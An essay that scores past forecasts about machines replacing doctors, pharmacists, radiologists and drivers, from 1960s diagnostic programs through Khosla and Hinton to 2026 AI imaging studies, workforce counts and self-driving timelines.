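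Rules interfere with each other. Suppose a programmer adds a rule that a fever soon after starting a new drug suggests a reaction to the drug. The rule is sensible by itself, but it may disrupt how the program diagnoses every infection it recognises partly by fever, so the programmer has to check the new rule against all the old ones. Schwartz and colleagues thought internal medicine was so broad that capturing it in rules might be impossible. Rules also recorded what experts did but not why. The same technique worked well for finding faults in telephone lines, where the subject was narrow and a missed fault was not fatal.

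Other programs matched the patient against stored profiles of diseases. They weighted each finding by how often it occurs in the disease, how strongly it suggests the disease, and how much it matters clinically, so that massive bleeding counted for more than back pain. They then combined the weights into a score and ranked the possible diagnoses. One such program, the Present Illness Program, treated all diseases as competing explanations and therefore did poorly when a patient had two at once. A larger program, INTERNIST, avoided this problem by setting some diseases aside to consider later.

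But real patients often don't match a profile. Their illnesses change over time, and an earlier treatment or a second disease can alter the signs of the first. The matching programs could not handle any of this. They also could not explain how they reached a conclusion, so the physician responsible for the patient had little reason to trust them.

By 1987 researchers had moved on to programs that reasoned about causes. If a patient's reported bleeding was too slight to explain the anaemia, such a program would look for another source of bleeding or flag a possible laboratory error. This is much closer to what a good doctor does, but the programs were too slow to be practical when they examined every case in full detail.

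Schwartz and colleagues then made a new forecast. They thought it "still seems possible" that a range of programs would greatly assist physicians by 2000, but "highly unlikely" that this would happen much sooner. They were right that it would not happen much sooner. It had not happened by 2000 either, though a forecast that only called it possible can hardly be wrong. In 2000 Ackerman could name several diagnostic programs, including DxPlain and a descendant of INTERNIST, but found that most physicians barely had time to make a considered diagnosis. Ackerman blamed medical politics for confining the programs to the role of assistants, on the principle that only a physician can make a diagnosis. Politics probably played a part, but programs with the faults listed in 1987 would have remained assistants anyway.

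A less ambitious forecast from the same decade has held up better. Levinson and Dambro (1984), in *Medical Applications of Computers*, expected computers to make physicians more effective, but only under a physician's direction, and to change little about the human side of the work. They set no date, so it is hard to give them much credit.

### The post-physician era

Maxmen (1976), in *The post-physician era*, predicted that physicians would be obsolete in about fifty years. Jerrold Maxmen was a physician, as was Stanley Lesse of Columbia University, who published a similar forecast in 1981. Warren McConnell, of the American Society of Hospital Pharmacists, summarised both books in *A 20–20 Vision* (McConnell, 1983), a lecture about what his own profession would look like in 2023. By his account, both men expected private medical practice to disappear in the first decade of the twenty-first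 century. By 2000 most of the physicians then in training would have become "medics", assistants to machines that diagnosed patients and chose their treatment. A smaller group of generalists would rank above the medics and supervise the programming.

Maxmen predicted that patients would get used to nurse practitioners and physician's assistants, who would rely more and more on computers. He thought physicians would lose interest in work that a medic with a computer could do better, and would help to make themselves obsolete.

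McConnell variously predicts that physicians will be extinct in about 2023, in 2025, or 40 to 50 years after 1983. On the most generous reading, the deadline is 2033, but the intermediate dates have passed. Physicians did not become medics by 2000, and in 2012 about 60 percent of American physicians still worked in private practices, according to the American Medical Association. That share had fallen to about 42 percent by 2024, but mainly because hospitals, insurers and investors bought practices. Maxmen was right that patients would accept nurse practitioners. The United States now has more than 250,000 of them, but the number of physicians has grown too.

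McConnell promised two scenarios, one from Maxmen and one from Lesse, but found them "strikingly similar" and made a single forecast for pharmacists. He took the society's official list of ten clinical functions, such as taking medication histories and monitoring drug therapy, and concluded that machines or medics would take over nine of them by about 2025. Only research would still need someone with a clinical pharmacist's level of training. Pharmacists would lose their dispensing and administrative work even earlier. Of the health professionals then working in hospitals, only the practical nurse at the bedside would still be needed.

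McConnell said openly that all of this assumed Maxmen and Lesse were correct. They were not, so his forecast about pharmacists was never strictly tested. Some of his other claims did not depend on that assumption. He thought that drug information services would probably be fully automated by 1990, which was much too early. He also said that computers had already outperformed physicians at diagnosing a wide range of illnesses. Some had done so in narrow trials, but four years later Schwartz and colleagues could find hardly any in practical use. Believing that diagnosis was nearly solved would have made forty years seem like plenty of time to automate the rest.

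The lecture also included a good reason to expect more work for doctors and pharmacists. McConnell cited an official projection that the number of Americans aged 65 and over would rise from 25 million to more than 55 million by 2035, and noted that older people used almost four times as much hospital care as the average person. The 2020 census had already counted more than 55 million, about fifteen years earlier than projected. The forecast about physicians has not yet come true.

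### Khosla's 80 percent

The best-known forecast about physicians from the 2010s comes from Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist and co-founder of Sun Microsystems. People usually quote it as a prediction that machines would replace 80 percent of doctors. *Vinod Khosla*, an entry in the catalogue Boys Who Cried AI, includes the deadline "within the next decade" in the quotation, attributes it to Khosla's January 2012 TechCrunch article, and marks the prediction wrong because physician employment had grown by 2022. The quotation does not appear in the copy of the article on the website of Khosla's firm.

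*Do We Need Doctors or Algorithms?* gives a timetable, with question marks in it. Software would offer patients a second opinion in three to seven years and amplify physicians' own abilities in five or ten. Khosla expected to be able, within 10 to 15 years, to ask a phone for a medical opinion and get a much more accurate one than an average physician gave in 2012. This prediction about capability, due between 2022 and 2027, was conditional on continued investment and on the American Medical Association not blocking the technology. Khosla gave no date for the displacement of doctors, but wrote that people would "eventually" not need the average doctor and that a world mostly without such doctors was "more likely than not". The top 10 or 20 percent of doctors would be needed for at least two more decades, to help the software improve.

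The 80 percent figure was first applied to doctors that August, when Khosla spoke at a conference in San Francisco. According to *Vinod Khosla* (Liu, 2012), a family physician's account of the talk, Khosla said that machines could replace 80 percent of doctors but gave no deadline. In an interview in MIT Technology Review's *More Phones, Fewer Doctors* (2014), he applied the figure to what doctors do. In a longer paper, available through O'Reilly, he applied it to the time doctors spend on medicine and explicitly denied that 80 percent of physicians would be replaced. If Liu heard him correctly, Khosla had greatly weakened his original claim.

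Khosla's motives also make it less clear that he was predicting job losses for doctors. He told Xconomy, in *Vinod Khosla on A.I., Health, and the Future of Working (or Not)*, that he had begun by thinking about India, where even an unlimited budget could not produce enough medical schools and professors. Software that treats people who have no doctor does not put existing doctors out of work.

Khosla made some of these forecasts nearly impossible to prove wrong. His slides *2030*, subtitled as an exercise in speculation, include the line "I will be wrong on the specifics but directionally right". The claim about the average physician, which came with a date, should be scored separately.

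#### Watson for Oncology

Khosla's article pointed to IBM's Watson, which had beaten two champions at the quiz show Jeopardy in 2011. He thought that, given enough data, 90 percent of medical diagnosis was easier than Jeopardy. IBM then put the Watson name on several medical products. The most prominent, Watson for Oncology, recommended treatments for patients already diagnosed with cancer and did not make diagnoses itself. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York helped train it.

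IBM's main evidence for Watson for Oncology was its agreement with human specialists. At a hospital group in Bangalore, its recommendations matched those of a panel of cancer doctors in 93 percent of 638 breast cancer cases. At a South Korean hospital, agreement was about 49 percent for colon cancer. Neither result shows whether patients did better. A system that copied the panel would score 100 percent without improving on its decisions, and a disagreement could mean that either side was wrong, or that local doctors could not get the same drugs.

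In 2018 the health news outlet STAT reported that internal IBM documents described unsafe and incorrect recommendations from Watson. A separate Watson project at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas had already ended without being used to treat patients. It had cost about $62 million, according to a University of Texas audit. IBM agreed to sell its health data business in January 2022.

IBM's bet on Watson was wrong as a forecast about adoption. Watson's failure is weaker evidence against Khosla's claim about diagnosis, because the systems that later did well used different methods and drew little from Watson.

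### What machines can now do, and what they may do alone

The best evidence on the claim for which Khosla gave a date comes from 2024 and 2025. Microsoft researchers tested a system called MAI-DxO on 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. The system had to request each piece of the patient's history and order each test, as a doctor would. It diagnosed up to 85.5 percent of the cases correctly, while 21 practising physicians who attempted some of the same cases averaged 20 percent. The comparison put the physicians at a disadvantage because they could not consult colleagues, search engines or reference books, and most were generalists facing cases they would normally refer.

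A Google study used more ordinary cases. Its chatbot AMIE and 20 primary-care physicians held text chats with actors playing patients in 159 scenarios. Specialists who reviewed the conversations rated the chatbot higher on 30 of 32 measures, including diagnostic accuracy. Doctors don't usually work by text chat, and neither study required anyone to examine a real patient. But Khosla's claim was about asking a phone for an opinion, which doesn't involve a physical exam either. On that wording, the forecast came true about thirteen years after he made it, within the period he gave. If he meant he was 90 percent confident when he wrote "I doubt very much" that it would fail, the Brier score is 0.01.

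The older hope that computers would extend the physician's intellect has been slower to come true, even with good software. In a trial published in 2024, 50 American physicians worked through written cases, and half of the physicians had access to the language model GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored 76 percent on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Results from real clinics are more encouraging. A 2025 study by OpenAI and Penda Health covered nearly 40,000 visits to Penda's clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians whose software checked their decisions made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors than colleagues without it.

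*Computerization and the future of primary care*, a survey of 720 British general practitioners published in 2018, found that 68 percent thought it unlikely that technology would ever fully replace physicians in diagnosis. That prediction is still unsettled, because fully replacing them would include doing physical examinations. Ninety-four percent thought technology would never provide empathic care as well as the average GP. In 2023, health professionals compared answers from ChatGPT and from physicians to 195 medical questions on a public internet forum, without knowing which was which. They rated 45 percent of ChatGPT's answers empathetic, against 5 percent of the physicians'. Hurried replies to strangers are a poor sample of a GP's care, but the GPs' prediction that technology would never match them on empathy now looks overconfident.

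Regulators let machines do much less alone than these scores might suggest. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR to detect diabetic eye disease, but no other condition, from photographs without a clinician interpreting them. In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. Physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and after that the system needs no doctor's approval. It may not start a patient on a new drug. For nearly all other medical decisions, American law still requires a licensed clinician to take responsibility.

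### The headcounts

The American Medical Association counted about 334,000 physicians in the United States in 1970 and 814,000 in 2000, the deadline for Schwartz's forecast. The population grew by less than 40 percent over those years, so the number of physicians per person rose by about three-quarters. State medical boards, which count only physicians with active licences, listed about 878,000 in 2012, when Khosla wrote, and 1.04 million in 2022.

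The number of pharmacists also grew. US government surveys found roughly 160,000 at work in 1983 and well over 300,000 in 2023, the year McConnell had envisioned. More than a quarter of today's pharmacists work in hospitals. The totals might have been different without computers, but they contradict any forecast that either profession would disappear.

| Forecast | Deadline | What it claimed | Result by December 2026 |
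| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zworykin, 1962 | 2012 | Lifelong records and a diagnostic computer give doctors more time | Records about on time; diagnosis over a decade too early; no time saved |
| Schwartz, 1970 | 2000 | Computers powerfully extend the physician's intellect | About 25 years too early |
| Maxmen, 1976 | About 2025 | Physicians become obsolete | Wrong on displacement; machine diagnosis came decades later than he expected |
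| McConnell, 1983 | About 2025 | Nine of ten clinical pharmacy functions pass to machines or medics, if Maxmen is right | Condition failed; pharmacist numbers about doubled |
| Khosla, 2012 | 2022–2027 | A phone gives better opinions than the average physician | Right and on time, for cases described in words |
| Khosla, 2012 | None | Patients no longer need the average doctor | Cannot be scored; physician numbers still rising in 2022 |

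## Radiologists: the 2016 prediction after ten years

In October 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would outdo radiologists within five years, but added, "It might be ten years." *Is the Singularity Near?*, an essay by a mostly retired radiologist, reprints the passage. Two other prominent AI researchers, Richard Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, were on stage with him. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls no pushback, and The Decoder reports that the video shows Sutton nodding.

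The statement combines a claim that software will read images better than radiologists in five to ten years with advice to stop training people for the job. Tests comparing software with radiologists can settle the claim. Whether the advice was good depends on how much work radiologists have had since. Like Keenable's list, Boys Who Cried AI's *Geoffrey Hinton* judges the forecast by the number of radiologists. It also leaves out the hedge and sets the deadline at 2021, although the ten years ran out in October 2026.

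### Other forecasts of the time

In June 2016 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, told The Economist that a radiologist might be in more danger from machines than his own executive assistant, who did too many different things for a machine to take over soon. It was sensible to expect a varied job to last longer, but radiologists do many different things too. John Mongan, a radiologist and AI expert at the University of California, San Francisco, says in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Premature Autopsy* that the forecasters "understood computer vision but didn't really understand radiology". At least in employment, executive assistants have fared worse than radiologists. US government surveys counted more than 600,000 executive assistants in 2016 and about half a million in 2023, while the number of radiologists rose.

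In November 2017, Ng's group at Stanford released CheXNet, a program that looked for pneumonia on chest X-rays, and Ng announced it on Twitter by asking whether radiologists should worry about their jobs. In a test on 420 X-rays, the program had scored slightly higher than the average of four radiologists. In 2021, in remarks that IEEE Spectrum reported, Ng explained why such results had had little effect on practice. Ng said that a program trained and tested at one hospital performs noticeably worse at an older hospital down the street, where the machines and settings differ, but a human radiologist doesn't.

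The physicians Ziad Obermeyer and Ezekiel Emanuel published the most detailed forecast, in the New England Journal of Medicine, about a month before Hinton spoke. They wrote that machine learning would displace much of the work of radiologists and of anatomical pathologists, who examine tissue under a microscope, within years rather than decades. This is an adoption claim, because it predicts what would happen to the work, and after ten years it looks too early for both specialties. That December, in *The End of Radiology?*, Emanuel and Katie Chockley added that machine learning could end radiology as a thriving specialty, which has not happened either.

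Obermeyer and Emanuel's argument was weaker for pathologists than for radiologists. They reasoned that both specialties mostly interpret digitised images, which a hospital can feed straight to an algorithm. Radiology had gone digital by 2016, but American pathologists still worked mainly with glass slides. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first cleared a scanner for making primary diagnoses from digital slides in 2017, and it authorised the first AI program for pathology, an aid for finding prostate cancer, in 2021.

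Headcounts can also mislead in pathology. Metter and colleagues reported in 2019 that the number of American pathologists had fallen from about 15,600 to 12,800 between 2007 and 2017. That decline was not evidence for the 2016 forecasts, because pathologists had hardly any AI at the time. Robboy and colleagues then found that the count had missed thousands of subspecialists.

Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, predicted that AI would not replace radiologists, but that radiologists who used AI would replace those who didn't. People in the field still repeat this, as does a 2026 overview in Knowable Magazine. AI has not replaced radiologists, but there is little sign that those who use it are replacing those who don't, because hospitals that are short of radiologists have no reason to dismiss the ones who don't use AI.

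### Can software read images better than radiologists?

Software did not meet Hinton's five-year date. In September 2021, a month before that date, Freeman and colleagues published a review in the BMJ of the evidence on AI in breast screening. In the large studies, 34 of 36 AI systems were less accurate than a single radiologist, and all 36 were less accurate than two or more radiologists deciding together. One exception was a system Google had reported in 2020, which outperformed six radiologists. But deep learning was not better across radiology, since it was not generally better in breast screening, one of the most heavily studied uses of AI in medicine.

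Later evidence is much more favourable. MASAI, a trial in Sweden's public breast screening programme, randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to one of two routines in 2021 and 2022. In the standard routine, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, software estimated the risk of cancer and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists then read the mammograms with the highest risk, and one radiologist read the rest.

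The review *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an interim analysis of the first 80,000 women, in which screening detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports that in the full trial screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, and that radiologists had 44 percent less reading to do with AI.

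Finding more cancers is not always an improvement, because some would never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore the number of cancers that screening missed and that were diagnosed before the next round or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI routine as no worse if the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio stayed below 1.20. The interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the AI routine met that standard, but the apparent 12 percent reduction could easily be chance. The AI routine also caught a larger share of all cancers, 80.5 percent against 73.8, with no more false alarms.

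MASAI supports Obermeyer and Emanuel, who had singled out the second reader of mammograms as someone an algorithm could replace. It is much weaker evidence about Hinton's claim, because a radiologist read every mammogram in both groups. The same is true of *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study of more than 460,000 women. Radiologists found about 18 percent more cancers with AI, but they chose when to use it, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

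#### Software on its own

Pancreatic cancer detection allows a more direct comparison between AI and radiologists. *Artificial intelligence and radiologists in pancreatic cancer* describes PANORAMA, a study that trained a system on CT scans from about 2,300 patients and tested it on 1,130 others from hospitals in the Netherlands, Sweden and Norway. The system was more accurate than experienced radiologists, according to EMJ's *AI Outperforms Radiologists in Pancreatic Cancer Detection*.

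Another program, REDMOD, looks for pancreatic cancer on scans taken before diagnosis. HealthDay's *AI Model IDs Pancreatic Ductal Adenocarcinoma at Prediagnostic Stage* reports that it flagged 73 percent of such cases, typically more than a year before the diagnosis, while radiologists flagged 39 percent. The test set included only 63 patients who went on to have the disease. They made up about an eighth of the set, a much larger share than among ordinary patients, so false alarms would be a much bigger problem in practice.

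For years, the standard objection to such results was that each program looked for only one thing. Gans, drawing on an article by Deena Mousa, explained in 2025 that a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of models to cover even a modest part of a day's work. Gans also thought AI was "far, far away" from diagnosing an image without being told what to look for.

On 18 September 2026, *Science* published a paper on DAMO RADAR, a model that looks for 146 conditions in 18 organs on contrast-enhanced CT scans of the abdomen. Alibaba's DAMO Academy developed it with a Zhejiang University hospital and other institutions. *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 (The Paper), explains that the model learned from scans paired with doctors' reports. It first identifies each organ, then links that part of the scan to what the report says about it, so doctors do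 not have to outline every lesion by hand.

On nearly 40,000 real examinations, RADAR had an average AUC of 0.913, which means it gave a random patient with a condition a higher score than a random patient without it about 91 percent of the time. The researchers also compared it with 26 radiologists from 14 institutions on scans of 300 patients. Its average performance was better than that of all 15 juniors and eight of the 11 seniors. The other three seniors did slightly better than RADAR. In ordinary work a radiologist would also know something about the patient's symptoms, history and blood tests.

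RADAR was much less impressive at telling one kind of tumour from another. In *Generalist CT Foundation Models for Liver Tumor Differentiation*, Yamagishi, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) ran it on scans of 517 patients with liver tumours and took its highest-scoring tumour type as its answer. It was right in 54 percent of cases, compared with 42 percent for always answering "metastasis". It labelled 129 of 421 malignant tumours as haemangiomas, which are benign. In practice, that mistake could delay a patient's cancer treatment.

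The likely reason is that RADAR scores each condition separately and never learned to choose between them. Without changing the model, Yamagishi and colleagues trained a simple classifier on its internal features, using scans from four stages of the contrast injection instead of one. Accuracy rose to 80 percent, and the classifier labelled only five of the 421 malignant tumours as haemangiomas. RADAR's internal features therefore contained much of the relevant information, but its scores did not reflect it. On 82 scans from another hospital, however, a version of the classifier got 66 percent right, compared with 72 percent for the unmodified model. No radiologists read the same scans, so the study cannot show how far behind them the model was.

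General chatbots have done worse, but have improved quickly. Radiology's Last Exam is a set of difficult cases compiled at Ashoka University in India. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) gives the scores on its first 50 cases. Specialist radiologists got 83 percent right and trainees 45 percent. The best model in September 2025 got 30 percent, and by November Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 51 to 57 percent, depending on how the researchers ran it.

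A second version, released in 2026 with 200 cases, accepts "I don't know" as an answer and deducts points for confident wrong answers. Radiologists scored 989 points out of 2,000, and the best of 16 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. By share of correct answers alone, the best models almost matched the radiologists. Most of the remaining gap came from models guessing when they should have passed the case to someone else.

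Whether Hinton's forecast was right depends on which radiologists and which images it covers. By late 2026, software read several important kinds of scan better than a typical radiologist. But none of these tests covers everything a radiologist reads in a week, which includes MRI, ultrasound and plain X-rays, and the best radiologists still beat RADAR. The more generous standard, beating a typical radiologist on several important kinds of scan, seems closer to what Hinton said, since he didn't mention the best radiologists or every kind of image. By that standard, his forecast came true about five years after its main date and just within the longer period he allowed as a hedge.

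If "completely obvious" meant 90 percent confidence, the five-year version of the prediction gets a Brier score of 0.81, which is very bad on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The ten-year version scores close to 0 if read generously and close to 1 if read strictly.

### Who reads the scans now

Radiology uses AI more than any other part of medicine. About three-quarters of the 1,400 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by early 2026 were for radiology, according to Knowable Magazine. The Mayo Clinic has more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology and cardiology. But having this many cleared devices does not mean that most radiologists use them. A resident who wrote about the subject for The New Republic in 2024 had one rudimentary AI package at work.

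Hardly any of this software works without a radiologist. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read. Mousa adds that a company needs new approval for a model after retraining it, and that malpractice insurers dislike covering automated diagnosis because one fault could harm many patients. Europe has gone slightly further. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained certification there for software that reports on normal chest X-rays by itself.

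There is also a medical reason to keep both readers. Langlotz imagines software that finds 95 percent of lung nodules and a radiologist who finds 90 percent. If their mistakes were unrelated, together they would miss one nodule in 200, compared with one in 20 for the software alone. Real teams do worse because people defer to the software. Knowable Magazine mentions a study in which even experienced radiologists became much less accurate at reading mammograms when the software gave them a wrong answer.

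### Jobs, pay and training places

The claim that the number of US radiologists grew by 10 percent in ten years usually comes from the economist Christoph Herpfer. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, quotes the figure without the data behind it. The government's main employment survey can't be used to check it, because the survey had no separate code for radiologists in 2016. But Christensen and colleagues, at a research institute of the American College of Radiology, counted radiologists enrolled to treat Medicare patients and found an increase of 17 percent between 2014 and 2023. Although the years and the definition differ, this count makes 10 percent plausible and perhaps a little low. For comparison, the US population grew by roughly 6 percent over the decade.

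Many articles instead cite the Mayo Clinic in Rochester, Minnesota, where the number of radiologists grew by 55 percent, from about 260 to just over 400. Stempniak takes the percentage from the New York Times in *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. But it describes one famous hospital, which can grow by hiring radiologists away from others.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure | Change |
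| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US radiologists treating Medicare patients (Christensen and colleagues) | 30,723 in 2014 | 36,024 in 2023 | +17% |
| Radiologists at the Mayo Clinic (The Decoder) | about 260 in 2016 | over 400 in 2025 | about +55% |
| Average US pay (Gans; Quiroz-Gutierrez) | about $351,000 in 2015 | $571,000 in 2025 | +63% |
| US training places offered (Gans) | about 1,160 in 2024 | 1,208 in 2025 | +4% |

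The 2015 pay and the 2024 training places in the table are calculated from the reported increases. After inflation, the rise in pay is closer to 20 percent. The 1,208 training places were a record. In May 2026 a recruiting site counted 7,469 openings for radiologists, including 1,470 that had been open for more than 60 days. The total probably includes duplicates, since it equals about one opening for every five radiologists in the country. The openings older than 60 days are better evidence of a shortage. NIH's *Machine learning analysis of CT scans* (2026) also notes that the number of radiologists has not kept up with the use of CT.

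Two other figures often appear in this argument but don't belong in it. One is the College of Radiology's estimate that the supply of radiologists will grow by about 26 percent over the next three decades. This is itself a forecast, and it cannot show whether hospitals will want to employ all those radiologists in 2055. The other is a shortage of imaging technologists, who operate the scanners. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Patrick O'Donnell and Jones, 2026) sets Hinton's forecast beside an estimate that the San Francisco Bay Area has 600 fewer technologists than expected for its size. Technologists do not interpret images, which takes a medical degree, and Hinton's forecast was not about them.

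### Was the advice a separate mistake?

Gans, who has written about the economics of AI, thinks people should judge Hinton's prediction separately from his advice to stop training radiologists. Hinton was an expert on deep learning, and the prediction that AI could do the diagnostic part of radiology was about deep learning. But whether the advice is sound also depends on what else radiologists do, who is allowed to sign a report, and how many scans doctors order, and Hinton had no special knowledge of those things.

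The record supports that distinction. According to Mousa, diagnosis takes up only about a third of a radiologist's time. The rest goes to tasks such as supervising scans, talking to other doctors and teaching. In *Prediction Machines* (2018), Gans and two co-authors listed five roles that people would keep in the short and medium term, including choosing which image to take and overruling the machine. They left open whether radiologists or other specialists would fill those roles, so their forecast was cautious, but it was better than Hinton's.

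Despite this distinction, the advice was bad, because following it would have worsened the shortage of radiologists. Suppose American hospitals had taken no new radiology trainees from 2017. Trainees spend a year in general medicine, four in radiology and usually one more in a subspecialty, so the first missing class would have started work in 2023. By now four classes of roughly 1,100 would be missing, or about 12 percent of the profession.

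Training can also matter more when the software is good. In *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, Wu (2026) argues that people can safely hand over a task only if they know enough to notice when the machine is wrong, and worries that trainees who see the AI's answer first will never develop that skill. Wu would have them read the scan on their own before the answer appears. There is some evidence that even trained doctors lose skill. The Decoder cites a Polish study of doctors who regularly used AI during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, they found precancerous growths in 22.4 percent of examinations, down from 28.4 percent.

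### Did the forecast cause a shortage?

A forecast can change the outcome it predicts. If enough students had believed Hinton and avoided radiology, radiologists would have become scarcer and better paid, and the forecast would have looked wrong partly because students had acted on it.

There is decent evidence that the prediction worried students. In a Canadian survey that Gong and colleagues published in 2019, about one in six of the medical students who would otherwise have ranked radiology first said anxiety about AI kept them from considering it. Sit and colleagues surveyed 484 British medical students the following year, and 49 percent said AI made them less likely to choose radiology. Neither survey tracked the students' actual career decisions or can separate Hinton's influence from other talk about AI at the time. The evidence on actual decisions is mostly anecdotal, such as the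 New Republic writer's account of acquaintances who chose other careers. Tonie Reincke, a radiologist in Texas, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the hype might discourage students and worsen the shortage, but also described radiology as one of the most competitive specialties.

The figures on training places suggest that warnings about AI did not greatly reduce the supply of new radiologists. Hospitals have a limited number of places, so a student who chooses another specialty reduces the supply only if nobody else fills the place. Interest among American medical students had fallen in the early 2010s, when new radiologists had trouble finding jobs, and it recovered after about 2015, just as the warnings began. In the 2023 match, which assigns graduates to training places, diagnostic radiology was one of a handful of specialties to fill every place that began straight after medical school. Most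 radiology places begin a year later, and few of those go unfilled.

The timing doesn't fit well either. Training as a radiologist with a subspecialty takes ten or eleven years after college, so an undergraduate who gave up on the idea in late 2016 would not have finished by now anyway. Only people already in medical school could have affected today's shortage. Hinton may well have influenced who became a radiologist, and some good candidates may have chosen other specialties, but there is no sign that he noticeably changed the number of new radiologists.

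Hinton's forecast probably had more influence on the use of AI. According to Stempniak, it spurred Matthew Callstrom, who leads radiology at the Mayo Clinic, and his colleagues to set up a team to assess what AI could do for them. Callstrom had not believed AI would replace radiologists.

### Hinton's own revisions

Hinton has described his forecast in different ways since 2016. *Is the Singularity Near?* says that he substantially changed his view within months, once he learned how much of a radiologist's work does not involve interpreting images. In May 2025 he told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and meant only image analysis. AuntMinnieEurope's *Hinton admits mistake in predicting AI will replace radiologists* reports that he said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. By then he expected a radiologist and AI to interpret most images together.

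"Only image analysis" is a fair description of the forecast, but it does not fit the advice, since automating a third of the job would not justify closing a training programme. He was right about the direction only if he meant the machines' share of the reading, because the number of radiologists rose. In the June 2026 interview *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, he gave a much less flattering account, saying he had predicted that "in about 5 years radiologists wouldn't be reading scans anymore". That is an adoption claim without the hedge. It is plainly false and goes further than what he said in 2016.

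In 2023 Hinton gave a new date, predicting that deep learning would match radiologists in another 10 or 15 years, between 2033 and 2038. That may be too late, since RADAR already outperforms most of the radiologists in its test, at least on abdominal scans, seven years before the earlier date. *Is the Singularity Near?* made a stronger prediction in 2022, that within a decade computers would read images faster and more accurately than the best radiologists. That forecast has about five years left.

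## Drivers and translators: forecast wrongly in both directions

Most forecasts about doctors and radiologists were too early. Some forecasts about drivers and translators were also too early, one by about half a century. Others were wrong in the opposite direction, with careful people explaining why a machine could not do work that a machine later did.

### The left turn

In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Levy and Murnane tried to work out which jobs computers would leave to people. They reasoned that a computer could take over a task only if somebody could state the rules for it, because a programmer had to spell out every step. They thought approving a mortgage met this condition, since a credit score predicts fairly well whether a borrower will repay, but driving did not. They wrote of a left turn across oncoming traffic that "it is hard to imagine the set of rules"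 that could replicate what a driver does (quoted in Farnam Street's *The Glass Cage*).

A programmer might start with the rule "turn if the nearest oncoming car is at least six seconds away". But that car may be slowing down to turn as well, which would make it safe to go sooner. It may be hiding a cyclist. A pedestrian may be about to step into the side street, or a police officer may be waving everyone through a red light. Each exception needs another rule, and experienced drivers can't list the exceptions because they handle most of them without thinking.

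Levy and Murnane set no date. Memex's *Reflections on the revolution in automobiles* quotes a longer passage in which they called the problem enormously difficult "at present". They also acknowledged that the boundary between human and computer work moves, but driving was one of their main examples of work that computers could not easily take over. A reader choosing a career in 2004 might reasonably have expected that to hold for a few decades.

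Machine learning removed the need for anyone to state the rules. In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, Autor (2014) gives the example of recognizing chairs. An engineer who defines a chair as something with legs, a seat and a back will miss chairs without legs, but a looser definition includes tables. A learning program instead takes a large set of labelled pictures and adjusts itself until it can tell which ones show chairs.

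For a left turn, the examples can come from recorded traffic, which shows where the cars, cyclists and pedestrians were at one moment and where they went over the next few seconds. A program can predict what each will do, check the prediction against the recording, and correct itself, millions of times over. It may learn that a car drifting towards the kerb is probably about to turn, even if no programmer thought of that. Levy and Murnane were right that nobody could write down all the rules of driving, but wrong to treat that as an obstacle to automating it.

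Google revealed its self-driving cars in 2010, and some writers soon declared the 2004 argument refuted. Sampson, in *Predicting Job Automation*, says it "has been proven wrong" and cites a book from 2012. That was too early, because the cars still had a person at the wheel and, according to Memex, could go only about 50,000 miles on freeways without a major mistake. Autor compared them to a train on invisible tracks because they relied on maps that engineers had prepared by hand, and gave control back to the human when they met an unexpected detour or an officer directing traffic. A better date for the refutation is October 2020, when Google's sister company Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix, sixteen years after the argument was published.

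### Five years away

While economists were revising their views of what computers could do, people in the car business were promising driverless cars within about five years.

At the signing of a California law allowing tests of self-driving cars in September 2012, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that you could "count on one hand the number of years" until the public would experience the technology (Mountain View Voice, 2012). That meant within five years, or by September 2017. Waymo began taking volunteers from the public around Phoenix in April 2017, but with an employee behind the wheel. Brin was on time if those rides count, and about three years too early if the car has to drive without an employee at the wheel.

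Chris Urmson, who ran Google's project, was more specific. When a reporter asked in 2015 when people would be able to buy such a car, he indicated four years. He added that he had a 12-year-old son and said, "My goal is for him not to need a driver's license." Fortune (2015) reported that most car executives expected a commercial autonomous car to take a decade or more. The executives were closer, at least on cars for sale. Nobody was selling a car that didn't need a licensed driver in 2019 or at the end of 2025, so Urmson was at least six years too early.

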